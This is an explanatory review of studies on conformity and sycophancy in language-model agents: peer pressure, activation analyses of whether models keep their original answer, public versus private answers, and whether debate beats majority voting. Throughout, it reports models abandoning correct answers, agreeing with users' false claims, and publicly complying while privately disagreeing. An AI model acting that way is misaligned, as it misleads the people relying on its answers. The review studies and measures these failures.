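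The 83.3% is more than twice the rate among Asch's students, so gpt-oss-120B was not reproducing the textbook statistic. It behaved more like an actor playing a subject who conforms. In some replies it openly complied, giving the correct answer and then writing that it would go with the group's consensus. The label contained the word "conformity", so it may also have worked as an instruction. A false label, such as one calling the line task a study of a different bias, could separate these readings, but Bose has not tested one.

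Adding a sentence about personality to the instructions could make a model respond to a label that had previously had no effect. When the instructions also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, it conformed on 46.2% of labeled line trials but only 3.8% of labeled symbol trials, which suggests that its behaviour depended on the familiar materials. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7% of line trials and 85.8% of symbol trials, so its response carried over to new content much better.

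Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have been a response to such labels. This concern is reasonable for prompts that name the experiment, but many studies find conformity without naming it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's prompt only listed "answers from other participants", and frontier models still shifted towards those answers. Hussain and Nielbo's models abandoned many of their correct answers in favour of their peers' answers on ordinary exam questions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues gave agents a preference and then showed them peers who all favoured the opposite option. Five of the six models conformed.

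The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in Bose's test. But in BenchForm, the same model got 35.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong after its peers all gave the wrong answer. Instability could account for some of those errors, though probably not for the whole gap between 35.3% and zero. The difference in tasks is a likelier reason. Bose's models read descriptions of lines (one reply gives the correct line's length as 15 units), and comparing stated lengths leaves much less room for doubt than answering BenchForm's reasoning questions.

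Bose's null result also matches Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that frontier models ignored peers who chose a word far from the right meaning. It is harder to reconcile with Bellina and colleagues' finding that some vision models gave in to peers on images they had judged perfectly when alone. Judging images may leave more room for doubt than comparing numbers. Bose's result comes from three open models on one very easy task, so it cannot show that unlabeled conformity is rare in general.

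### When following the peers is right

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone answers. An agent that is right 70% of the time on such questions chooses A. Three peers, each also right 70% of the time, all choose B. If the four made their mistakes independently, only two things could have happened:

- A is right, so the agent is right and all three peers are wrong. The probability of these answers is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0189.
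- B is right, so the agent is wrong and all three peers are right. The probability is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1029.

The chance that the agent's own answer is right is 0.0189 / (0.0189 + 0.1029), or about 16%. The agent should therefore switch, and an experimenter who had scripted the three peers to be wrong would record the switch as conformity.

Now suppose that one peer worked out its answer and the other two repeated it. The repeats add no evidence, so the three peers count as one. The agent and that peer are each 70% reliable, so the odds are even and the agent has no reason to switch, although it still sees three peers disagreeing with it.

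The agent's own reliability matters just as much. If there are two options and three independent peers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree with the agent, it should keep its answer only if it is right more than about 93% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because independent mistakes are less likely to match. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, an agent that is also right 70% of the time would have only about a 2% chance of being right if all three peers agreed on a different answer.

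Most groups of agents fall somewhere between independence and pure repetition, since even copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. Their value depends on how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The last column of the table applies the paper's figures to an agent that is also right 65% of the time, reached its answer independently and faces three such reports against it.

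| Correlation between the reports | Independent reports they are worth | Chance the agent's own answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

Even a modest correlation greatly weakens the case for switching. At a correlation of 0.3, the agent should still lean towards the peers, but with far less confidence than if their three votes were independent.

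### How well models weigh their peers

Some of what models do looks like this kind of reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo found that across MMLU's 57 subjects, models conformed less where they were more accurate (a correlation of -0.92). On SimpleQA, models gave up their answers more often when these were numbers (77.5%) or dates (74.4%) than when they were people's names (59.8%), perhaps because a number is harder to check against other things a model knows. In Hao and colleagues' debates, only 37% of the GPT-4o agents' first answers to disputed questions were right, so the agents had good reason to listen to one another.

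To defer well on a particular question, though, an agent needs to know whether its own answer is likely to be right. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that a change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so to block only the harmful changes, an agent would already have to know when it was right. Hu measured this self-knowledge as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more reliable, by the model's own signals, than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect self-knowledge scores 1. Across six families of open models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89.

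Hu also altered the models' activations along the direction that tracked whether the models were right. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and helpful revisions increased or decreased together.

Agents also need to know how much their peers' answers depend on one another, and some current models can use that information very well when they have it. Shao and colleagues told four models exactly how reliable and how correlated a set of reports was, then asked for a probability. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports should get a weight of 1.70, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted them, with a weight of 2.64, and GPT-6 Luna gave them only 0.67 because it relied too heavily on the starting odds. The two accurate models could reason before answering, while the other two had reasoning turned off,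 which may explain some of the gap.

A common precaution is to tell a model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, this instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. In an ordinary debate, nobody can tell the agents how correlated the reports actually are.

Small open models give repeated text far too much weight. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on questions they had first answered correctly. A plain request to double-check led the models to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. Hu and Qu then inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and varied who appeared to be speaking:

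| Who asserts the wrong answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody ("The answer is B.") | 66.5% |
| Numbered people ("Person 1: The answer is B.") | 57.4% |
| Named people speaking conversationally | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

An answer asserted in the input was enough to shift the models, even without a peer. It had to be a real option, since asserting a nonexistent one led to an error rate of only 15.2%. The error rates are high partly because the asserted answer was usually the model's second choice, but a randomly chosen wrong answer still produced a rate of 60.7%.

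In a further test on two of the models, a single unattributed line reversed 91.6% of right answers, while six different named speakers reversed 62.7%. A sensible reader would give the six independent speakers more weight. The effect fell sharply when Hu and Qu described the same lines as an unrelated random string, so the models did treat the text as a sort of evidence, but they misjudged how strong it was.

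Empty arguments can also distort the weighing. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed susceptible and gave it one peer with a wrong answer. The model adopted that answer 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted that the answer was correct, and 78.2% of the time when the peer added paragraphs of generic text that never addressed the question. The same filler lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 23.8% to 11.8%. A false but specific argument was more persuasive than filler for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus.

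Agents may copy their peers with little regard to whether it improves their results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares people with agents in a search game where players guess locations over 15 rounds and can see some of one another's guesses. People copied a guess 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the standard language model agents. Copying was also less closely linked to payoffs among the agents than among people.

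Models can also give the group too little weight. *Steering the Herd* (2025) reports tests of information cascades, in which each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Language model agents overreacted to private evidence that contradicted what they already believed, so they needed a stronger public consensus than an ideal reasoner would before they joined a cascade.

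## After giving in, does a model still represent its first answer?

A model that has given in to its peers can still represent part of the reasoning behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found traces of that reasoning in four open models, though their strength varied greatly. Several other teams found that the wrong answer had overwritten the right one inside models that had given in. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ni and Zou looked for a fact behind the answer, while most of the other teams looked for the answer itself.

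### Proposed causes of conformity

One proposed cause of conformity is that models learn by predicting text, and speakers in text often agree. If three people in a transcript have just said "Rome", the next speaker will probably say it too. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, should then also conform, and they do. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested models from four families by showing them three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base version gave in at least as often as the version trained to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues had also found more conformity in base models.

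Another proposed cause is that a model may copy an answer because it is in the input, whoever gave it. The best evidence is that repeated lines with no speaker were enough to sway Hu and Qu's models. When the lines gave the right answer instead, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found components that do some of this copying. A model processes its input in layers, each containing attention heads that move information from earlier words to the current one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a user's wrong opinion began around layer 12 to affect the position where the answer starts, but the model retrieved an answer only after layer 16. Disabling a few of the early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the wrong agreement and barely reduced accuracy when the user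 gave no opinion. But when a user only asked "Are you sure?", the model's answer changed through a different set of heads, so copying can't explain every case.

The third proposed cause is preference training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This can teach sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that, roughly, training increases agreement if replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. They found that such gaps were common and came from the raters' own bias towards agreement.

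Preference training can't be the only cause of conformity, because base models conform too, and later training sometimes reduces it. When Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the peers' arguments in the model's own earlier turns, Qwen's base version gave in on 92.0% of questions and its instruction-trained version on 37.9%. The base-model results are less help in distinguishing prediction from copying, because copying others is often a good way to predict text.

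### A fact that nobody states

Ni and Zou used questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The first step leads to Spain and the second to Madrid. They call the middle fact, Spain, the "bridge". Each test ran as follows:

1. The agent answers alone, and the test continues only if it is right.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
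3. A moderator asks the agent to answer again, and Ni and Zou read its activations just before it does.

Nobody mentions Spain at any point, so if the activations point to Spain, the model must have worked it out.

Ni and Zou had first tried to read the answer itself, using multiple-choice letters. To test this method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The agent's own letter should still have been detectable, but it never ranked first in 1,000 cases. The method missed a known disagreement, so it couldn't show that an agent had been persuaded, and they switched to the bridge.

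They tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they fixed the hypotheses and the layers to read before collecting any test data.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

At each position in the text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the list into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step early:

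logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the list at some intermediate layer, norm rescales it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The explainer *J-Space* compares this to asking which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The weakness of the logit lens is that it assumes every layer encodes words the same way the last one does.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. It adds a matrix J, different for each layer, that translates the list into the last layer's terms:

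Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change to each number in h would change each number in the final list. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions. The average captures what a pattern of activations generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The lens can therefore show "Spain" even when the model's next word will be "Rome".

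The lens is approximate. It works with single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of a model's layers. Judging by its title, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model.

### How much of the first answer remained

Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 262,000. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge taken from another question. For example, if Spain made the top 100 in 90% of readings and the unrelated country did in 5%, the score would be 0.85. The table covers only agents that gave in, except for the columns showing how many agents gave in.

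| Model | Gave in | Bridge score, Jacobian lens | Bridge score, logit lens | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge remained clearly readable in Qwen3.5-4B, but that score is based on only 54 cases because few of its agents gave in. The bridge was weaker in Gemma and the larger Qwen, and almost absent in Llama. The signal was also faint, scoring 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other three models when Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 tokens.

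The evidence that the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens is weaker than it appears in the table. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had chosen layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of questions. When they compared ranks without a cut-off, the two lenses did equally well in Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better in Gemma. The bridge still ranked above the unrelated one in all four models.

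An agent that can see its earlier answer, "Madrid", could work backwards from it to the bridge, Spain. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)". The bridge was still readable in all four models, so they must have been able to compute it from the question. It was also readable in agents that heard their peers before giving any answer.

Hiding a model's first answer from it also changed how often it gave in. With the same questions and peers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when its first answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Some of the variation between conformity studies may therefore come from whether the model can see its first answer.

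Gemma agents also gave in more often when their peers wrongly placed the landmark in Italy before naming Rome (52%) than when the peers only named Rome (25%).

### Steering tests and negative results

If agents that gave in can still use the bridge, strengthening it should bring back the right answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the Jacobian lens's direction for the bridge to the activations. At the best strength, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when the direction was for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touched. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The method worked in every model, since adding the direction for the original answer brought that answer back 66–98% of the time.

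The tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou picked the best strength after seeing the results. Still, the results suggest that the Qwen models could get from the bridge to the right answer. Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, so being able to read a fact from a model doesn't show that the fact can change the model's answer.

Several other predictions failed or turned out to be uninformative:

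- Ni and Zou expected the bridge to be more readable in agents that had already answered once, even with that answer hidden. This was true only of Gemma.
- They correctly predicted that the bridge would be more readable when peers got the country right and the capital wrong. But those peers had written the country into the transcript, so the result says little about conformity.
- They planned a further test with people as the bridges, but abandoned it because it failed their own preliminary checks.

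Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely, and compared the most common stated answer with the answer read from the activations. In the first round, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate in every model. They could look for silent dissent only in Llama, because too few agents of the other models gave in to a peer. In the 29 Llama agents that gave in, the bridge score was 0.20, well above the 0.03 with scripted peers.

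### Studies that find the answer overwritten

Kumarappan and Mujoo located the effect of peers in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. When three peers argued for a wrong answer, the model gave in on 76% of the questions it had answered confidently alone. The researchers then used activation patching, copying activations from a run without peers into a run with them, one layer at a time. Patching had no effect at layer 12 or earlier. It began to work at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it restored about 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The drop in probability was therefore complete by layer 18, and attention heads had caused it.

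The change can also happen before an agent has written anything. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes interrupting agents just after they had read their peers' messages. Their answers at that point often matched their answers after the debate.

A single adviser has a similar effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same Llama model began to favor a user's wrong opinion at about layer 19. With the opinion present, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer, which suggests that the opinion kept the right answer from forming.

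Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, make the strongest claim, that the right answer is erased. They gave models medical questions with a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician", and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right option's letter from a model's activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes were right over 90% of the time without the hint, but only about 5% of the time on questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

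A score that far below chance means the probes were confidently detecting the wrong letter where the right one used to be. The model may still have had the knowledge behind the right answer. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, Gemma correctly reasoned that a patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. The reasoning stayed correct although the letter changed, much as in Ni and Zou's experiment.

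Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, also found that some internal signal of the error survives when a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the attention heads that signalled a false statement were largely the same ones that responded when a user asserted something false. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%. Meta's later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama cut sycophancy tenfold but left these heads in place.

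Some evidence, though, suggests that a model does not keep its first answer intact after giving in. Kumarappan and Mujoo reset the internal features that peer pressure had changed most. The probability of the peers' answer fell by 22 percentage points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5, and most of the rest went to other wrong answers. If the model had still represented the right answer intact, that answer should have gained more.

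### Asking agents in private

Researchers can also compare what an agent tells the group with what it says when the others can't see its reply. The two main studies that did this got opposite results.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) placed 20 agents in discussions of norms such as a return to the office five days a week. YS told 16 of them to oppose the norm privately. Across eight models, these agents were neutral or supportive in public 64–94% of the time. Their instructions also said that they wanted to fit in, but the rate was still 52–92% after YS removed that line and the suggestion that most people supported the norm. These agents complied without accepting the norm, but only in a limited sense. YS assigned their private views and kept them in the input throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a model would keep a view of its own.

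Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, gave most of their agents no such instructions. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them argued for a false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call. With no attackers, 0.6% ended up giving the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

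With three attackers, the agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, since they often hedged or ignored the claim in the discussion. When asked specifically for their own view, they kept 86% of their false answers, so the private answers weren't just summaries of the discussion.

These private answers still don't show whether the agents had accepted the claim, because the attackers' messages remained in the input. The two studies' results may differ because YS's agents could always reread their private view, while Huang and colleagues' agents had no written reminder of the truth beyond what the group had said.

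On opinion questions, agents can express more or less agreement without changing the option they choose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models debate political and social issues. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. But in more than 90% of comparisons, a model finished with the same option it had chosen at the start.

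### Representing a fact and believing it

Ni and Zou don't claim that their agents believed the original answer. A model may have to represent Spain just to understand a question about the Sagrada Familia, whatever answer it gives. Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, such as Italy, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. If representing a fact meant believing it, these agents would on average have believed two incompatible things. A belief should also guide what an agent does, and only the Qwen steering results offer any evidence of that.

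A low bridge score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, nearly all obeyed, and the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero in the other models, though the agents had heard no argument for the answer. They may have stopped working on the question once they knew what to say, and Llama's agents may have done the same when their peers were unanimous.

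It is also unclear how far these findings apply to larger models. Most of these activation studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Ni and Zou's largest had 27 billion. Even among open models, the mechanism seems to change with size. Pandey could alter the behaviour of small models by silencing a few heads, but this stopped working at 70 billion parameters, probably because other heads could perform the same function. Models of similar size also differ. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B represents agreement about facts and agreement about opinions similarly, while Llama-3.1-8B separates them more.

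These tests require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat them on the strongest models, but the companies that build those models could. Gurnee and colleagues have already used the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though not to study peer pressure.

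## Does debate still help when agents conform?

Debate often makes a group of agents more accurate than a single agent, but a simple vote on their answers from before the debate tends to do as well or better. This is partly due to conformity, since voting works because agents make different mistakes, and agents that follow one another end up making the same ones.

### How a vote removes errors

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

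- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360.
- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.

The total is 0.837, so the group is right about 84% of the time. If four agents copy the first, the vote contains only one independent opinion, and accuracy falls back to 70%. Two copiers are enough to cause the same drop, because three matching answers decide a vote of five. A single copier lowers accuracy to 78%.

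The harm from conformity depends on when agents copy each other. Suppose all five agents first answer alone, and then the minority joins the majority. The winning answer stays the same, so the group is still right 84% of the time, but each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. The debate therefore looks productive if we measure individual accuracy, even though the group's decision is no better. Hao and colleagues found this pattern, with higher individual accuracy but no gain in the majority vote.

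### Early results in favour of debate

Liang, He and colleagues gave an early argument for debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2024). They found that once a model reviewing its own work is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. A second agent might supply the objection that the first can't.

Some early gains from debate were very large. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) ran Du and colleagues' procedure with six copies of GPT-3.5 for ten rounds, and accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 53% for a single agent to 88%. Llama-3 improved only from 25% to 33% on the same problems, and on high-school exam questions GPT-3.5 gained one point and Mistral lost one.

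These comparisons are with a single agent, so they can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having six answers to count.

### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five identical agents and took a vote on the answers the agents gave before reading each other's. They then ran three forms of debate, in which agents read all their peers' answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. The table shows average accuracy in percent, using whichever form and length of debate did best for each model.

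| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

In these results, all of the gain over a single agent comes from voting, and debate then loses some of it. But the averages for Qwen depend heavily on two sets of maths problems. On one of them, simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate 76%. On the five sets other than those two, the same debate was slightly ahead of the vote, by 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five sets. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate changed accuracy by a point or less on all four tasks tested.

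Choi, Zhu and Li also found that debate had beaten voting in earlier studies partly because the software that extracts each agent's final answer from its text sometimes missed correct ones. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate beat voting on school maths problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When the agents had to put their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, reached a similar conclusion after testing five debate methods on nine benchmarks. None of the methods consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even when they used more computation.

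### The martingale result

Choi, Zhu and Li offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. (The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those, which averages out to the same share.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for every agent that gave it, including itself.

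If five identical agents start with the numbers 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, each has a 70% chance of being right. If all five answer correctly, each agent's numbers become 12 and 3, and its belief in the right answer rises to 80%. If only two do, the numbers become 9 and 6, and the belief falls to 60%. On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right, which raises the number for the right answer to 10.5 out of 15, so the average belief stays at 70%.

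In general, if the agent's numbers add up to S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers from agents with the same belief, then

expected new belief = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A single debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts average to zero over many debates.

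This result is about each agent's belief, but debate makes the group's vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote is right 83.7% of the time on the first answers and 82.6% of the time after one round of debate. Accuracy falls because all five agents have been influenced by the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

To test the model, Choi, Zhu and Li stopped debates on formal logic at several points and ran the next round five times from each. Average accuracy in the next round was always within about two percentage points of its previous value. They also describe accuracy over whole debates as essentially flat. This is true of most tasks, but Qwen's average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% after round one to 40% after round five. Accuracy can drop further in the first exchange. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of the arithmetic problems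 correctly, but agents averaged only 54% in the first round of debate. A martingale shouldn't fall like that, so something in the debate was harming the answers.

### When the martingale result fails

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail when they read different peers. Suppose three identical agents stand in a line, and each reads only itself and its neighbours. Each starts with a count of 1 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. If only the first agent answers correctly, their beliefs in the right answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is then 0.40, but the average of the three is 0.38, so the middle agent's belief will drop on average in the next round.

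The condition also fails when agents differ in ability. Debate should improve a weak agent surrounded by strong ones and worsen a strong agent surrounded by weak ones. Choi, Zhu and Li showed that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all the agents read one another and each agent's numbers add up to the same total. Under those conditions, mixing agents shifts accuracy from some to others without increasing the total.

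A more basic assumption is that agents only count their peers' answers. If right answers come with better arguments and agents notice, the expected belief in the right answer should rise. Hao and colleagues found some evidence of this, since agents did better than chance when their peers were evenly split.

Agents may also join a majority more often than its share of the group would predict. If five agents always joined the majority, their individual accuracy would rise from 70% to 84% in one round. Individual accuracy would therefore not be a martingale, but the majority vote would be no more accurate than before.

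Choi, Zhu and Li improved debate by making agents conform more. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Either rule raised the average accuracy of a two-round Qwen debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still just below the accuracy of a vote on the agents' first answers. When the researchers prevented agents from changing correct answers, accuracy rose to 82.3%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers, but the result shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon them.

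### Groups that get worse

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compared each group's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. After debate, all ten groups did worse on common-sense questions, seven did worse on exam questions, and four did worse on school maths problems. On average, scores fell by 3.4 points on each of the first two tasks and rose by 0.3 on the third.

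Debate barely changed the accuracy of groups made up only of the strongest model, and accuracy fell most in groups made up mostly of the weakest. A group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on the exam questions. A majority of strong agents didn't guarantee a gain either, since a group of two GPT agents and one Mistral agent fell from 82.8% to 80.8%, though a difference that small could be noise.

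Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to do so when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues did not ask agents to reconsider alone, so some of these changes might have happened without peers. Debate still lowered the group's accuracy, whatever caused each change.

Estornell and Liu explain why adding more copies of a model doesn't solve the problem of conformity. In their theory, a model bases its answer on what it infers the question is about, and each peer's message shifts that inference. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round will change the most likely interpretation approaches zero. If the agents share a misconception, perhaps because they learned from similar text, debate tends to settle on the answer that follows from it. The researchers also showed models 11 scripted answers, and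 the models repeated an answer more often when it appeared more times among the 11.

### Hiding who said what

A remedy for conformity that only makes agents more stubborn will also stop them from correcting their mistakes. In Hu's experiment on model activations, harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together. A good remedy has to reduce harmful revisions much more than helpful ones.

The simplest remedy for conformity is to remove the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) paired identical agents and looked at cases where they disagreed. Neither agent has better information on average, so an unbiased agent should keep its answer about as often as it takes its peer's. With labels, Qwen-32B took its peer's answer on 80% of medical questions and kept its own on 19%. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. Labels pushed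 agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

On the medical questions, hiding the labels made agents with the right answer 64.3% less likely to adopt a wrong one. It also made agents with a wrong answer 14.9% less likely to adopt the right one, so it blocks some useful corrections, but far fewer than the harmful changes it prevents.

Instructing agents to aim for accuracy did not help. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize their total payoff. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

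### Answering privately first

In standard debate, agents answer privately before they read one another's answers, but the final vote doesn't count those first answers. *Debate or Vote* found that voting on the first answers instead beat the best debates by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. This also takes less compute, because the agents don't have to read one another's messages. But it prevents agents from correcting one another, so it can't help a group in which most agents start out wrong.

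Private answers can also protect agents from conforming during a debate if the agents can still see them. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers far less often when it could see its own first answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often, so this protection is not reliable.

### Mixing model families

Different models should make less similar mistakes than copies of one model, which would make both voting and debate more useful. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary debate among three copies of Qwen3-8B with one among Qwen, Llama and GLM models of similar size. With the mixed group, accuracy rose from 60% to 66% on hard arithmetic and from 40% to 57% on graduate-level science questions. Giving three copies of Qwen different personas instead added only 1.5 points on the arithmetic and 0.7 on the science questions.

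The gain from mixing may come partly from the added models being stronger on those questions. Wu and colleagues did not report how each model performed alone. They also reported only accuracy for their mixed groups, which doesn't show whether mixing blocks useful corrections. Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of partners matters a great deal. A group with one agent from each of their three model families gained 5.6 points on exam questions by debating, but a group with one GPT agent and two Mistral agents lost 7.0.

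### Assigning a dissenter

Another possible remedy is to instruct one agent to argue against the majority, as a devil's advocate would. This remedy has the least direct evidence. Asch's results suggest that one ally can make people more willing to disagree, but in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct dissenter reduced conformity only slightly in larger models and not at all in the smallest ones.

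An assigned dissenter also argues against majorities that are right, which could do serious harm. In Huang and colleagues' work, a single attacker led almost half of the other agents to a false answer. The attackers were trying to mislead the group, so an honest dissenter might do less harm. Still, a dissenter makes sense only if the other agents can judge its arguments well, and agents with that ability would need a dissenter less.

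### Choosing which peers an agent reads

Estornell and Liu proposed removing some messages between rounds. One of their filters keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that a repeated opinion doesn't outweigh the rest. Another keeps the answers most relevant to the question. They also had a model look for misconceptions in each answer and correct them. Together, these steps raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions from 74% with ordinary debate to 79%, and Llama-3's on arithmetic from 33% to 48%. Used alone, some of the steps made debate worse.

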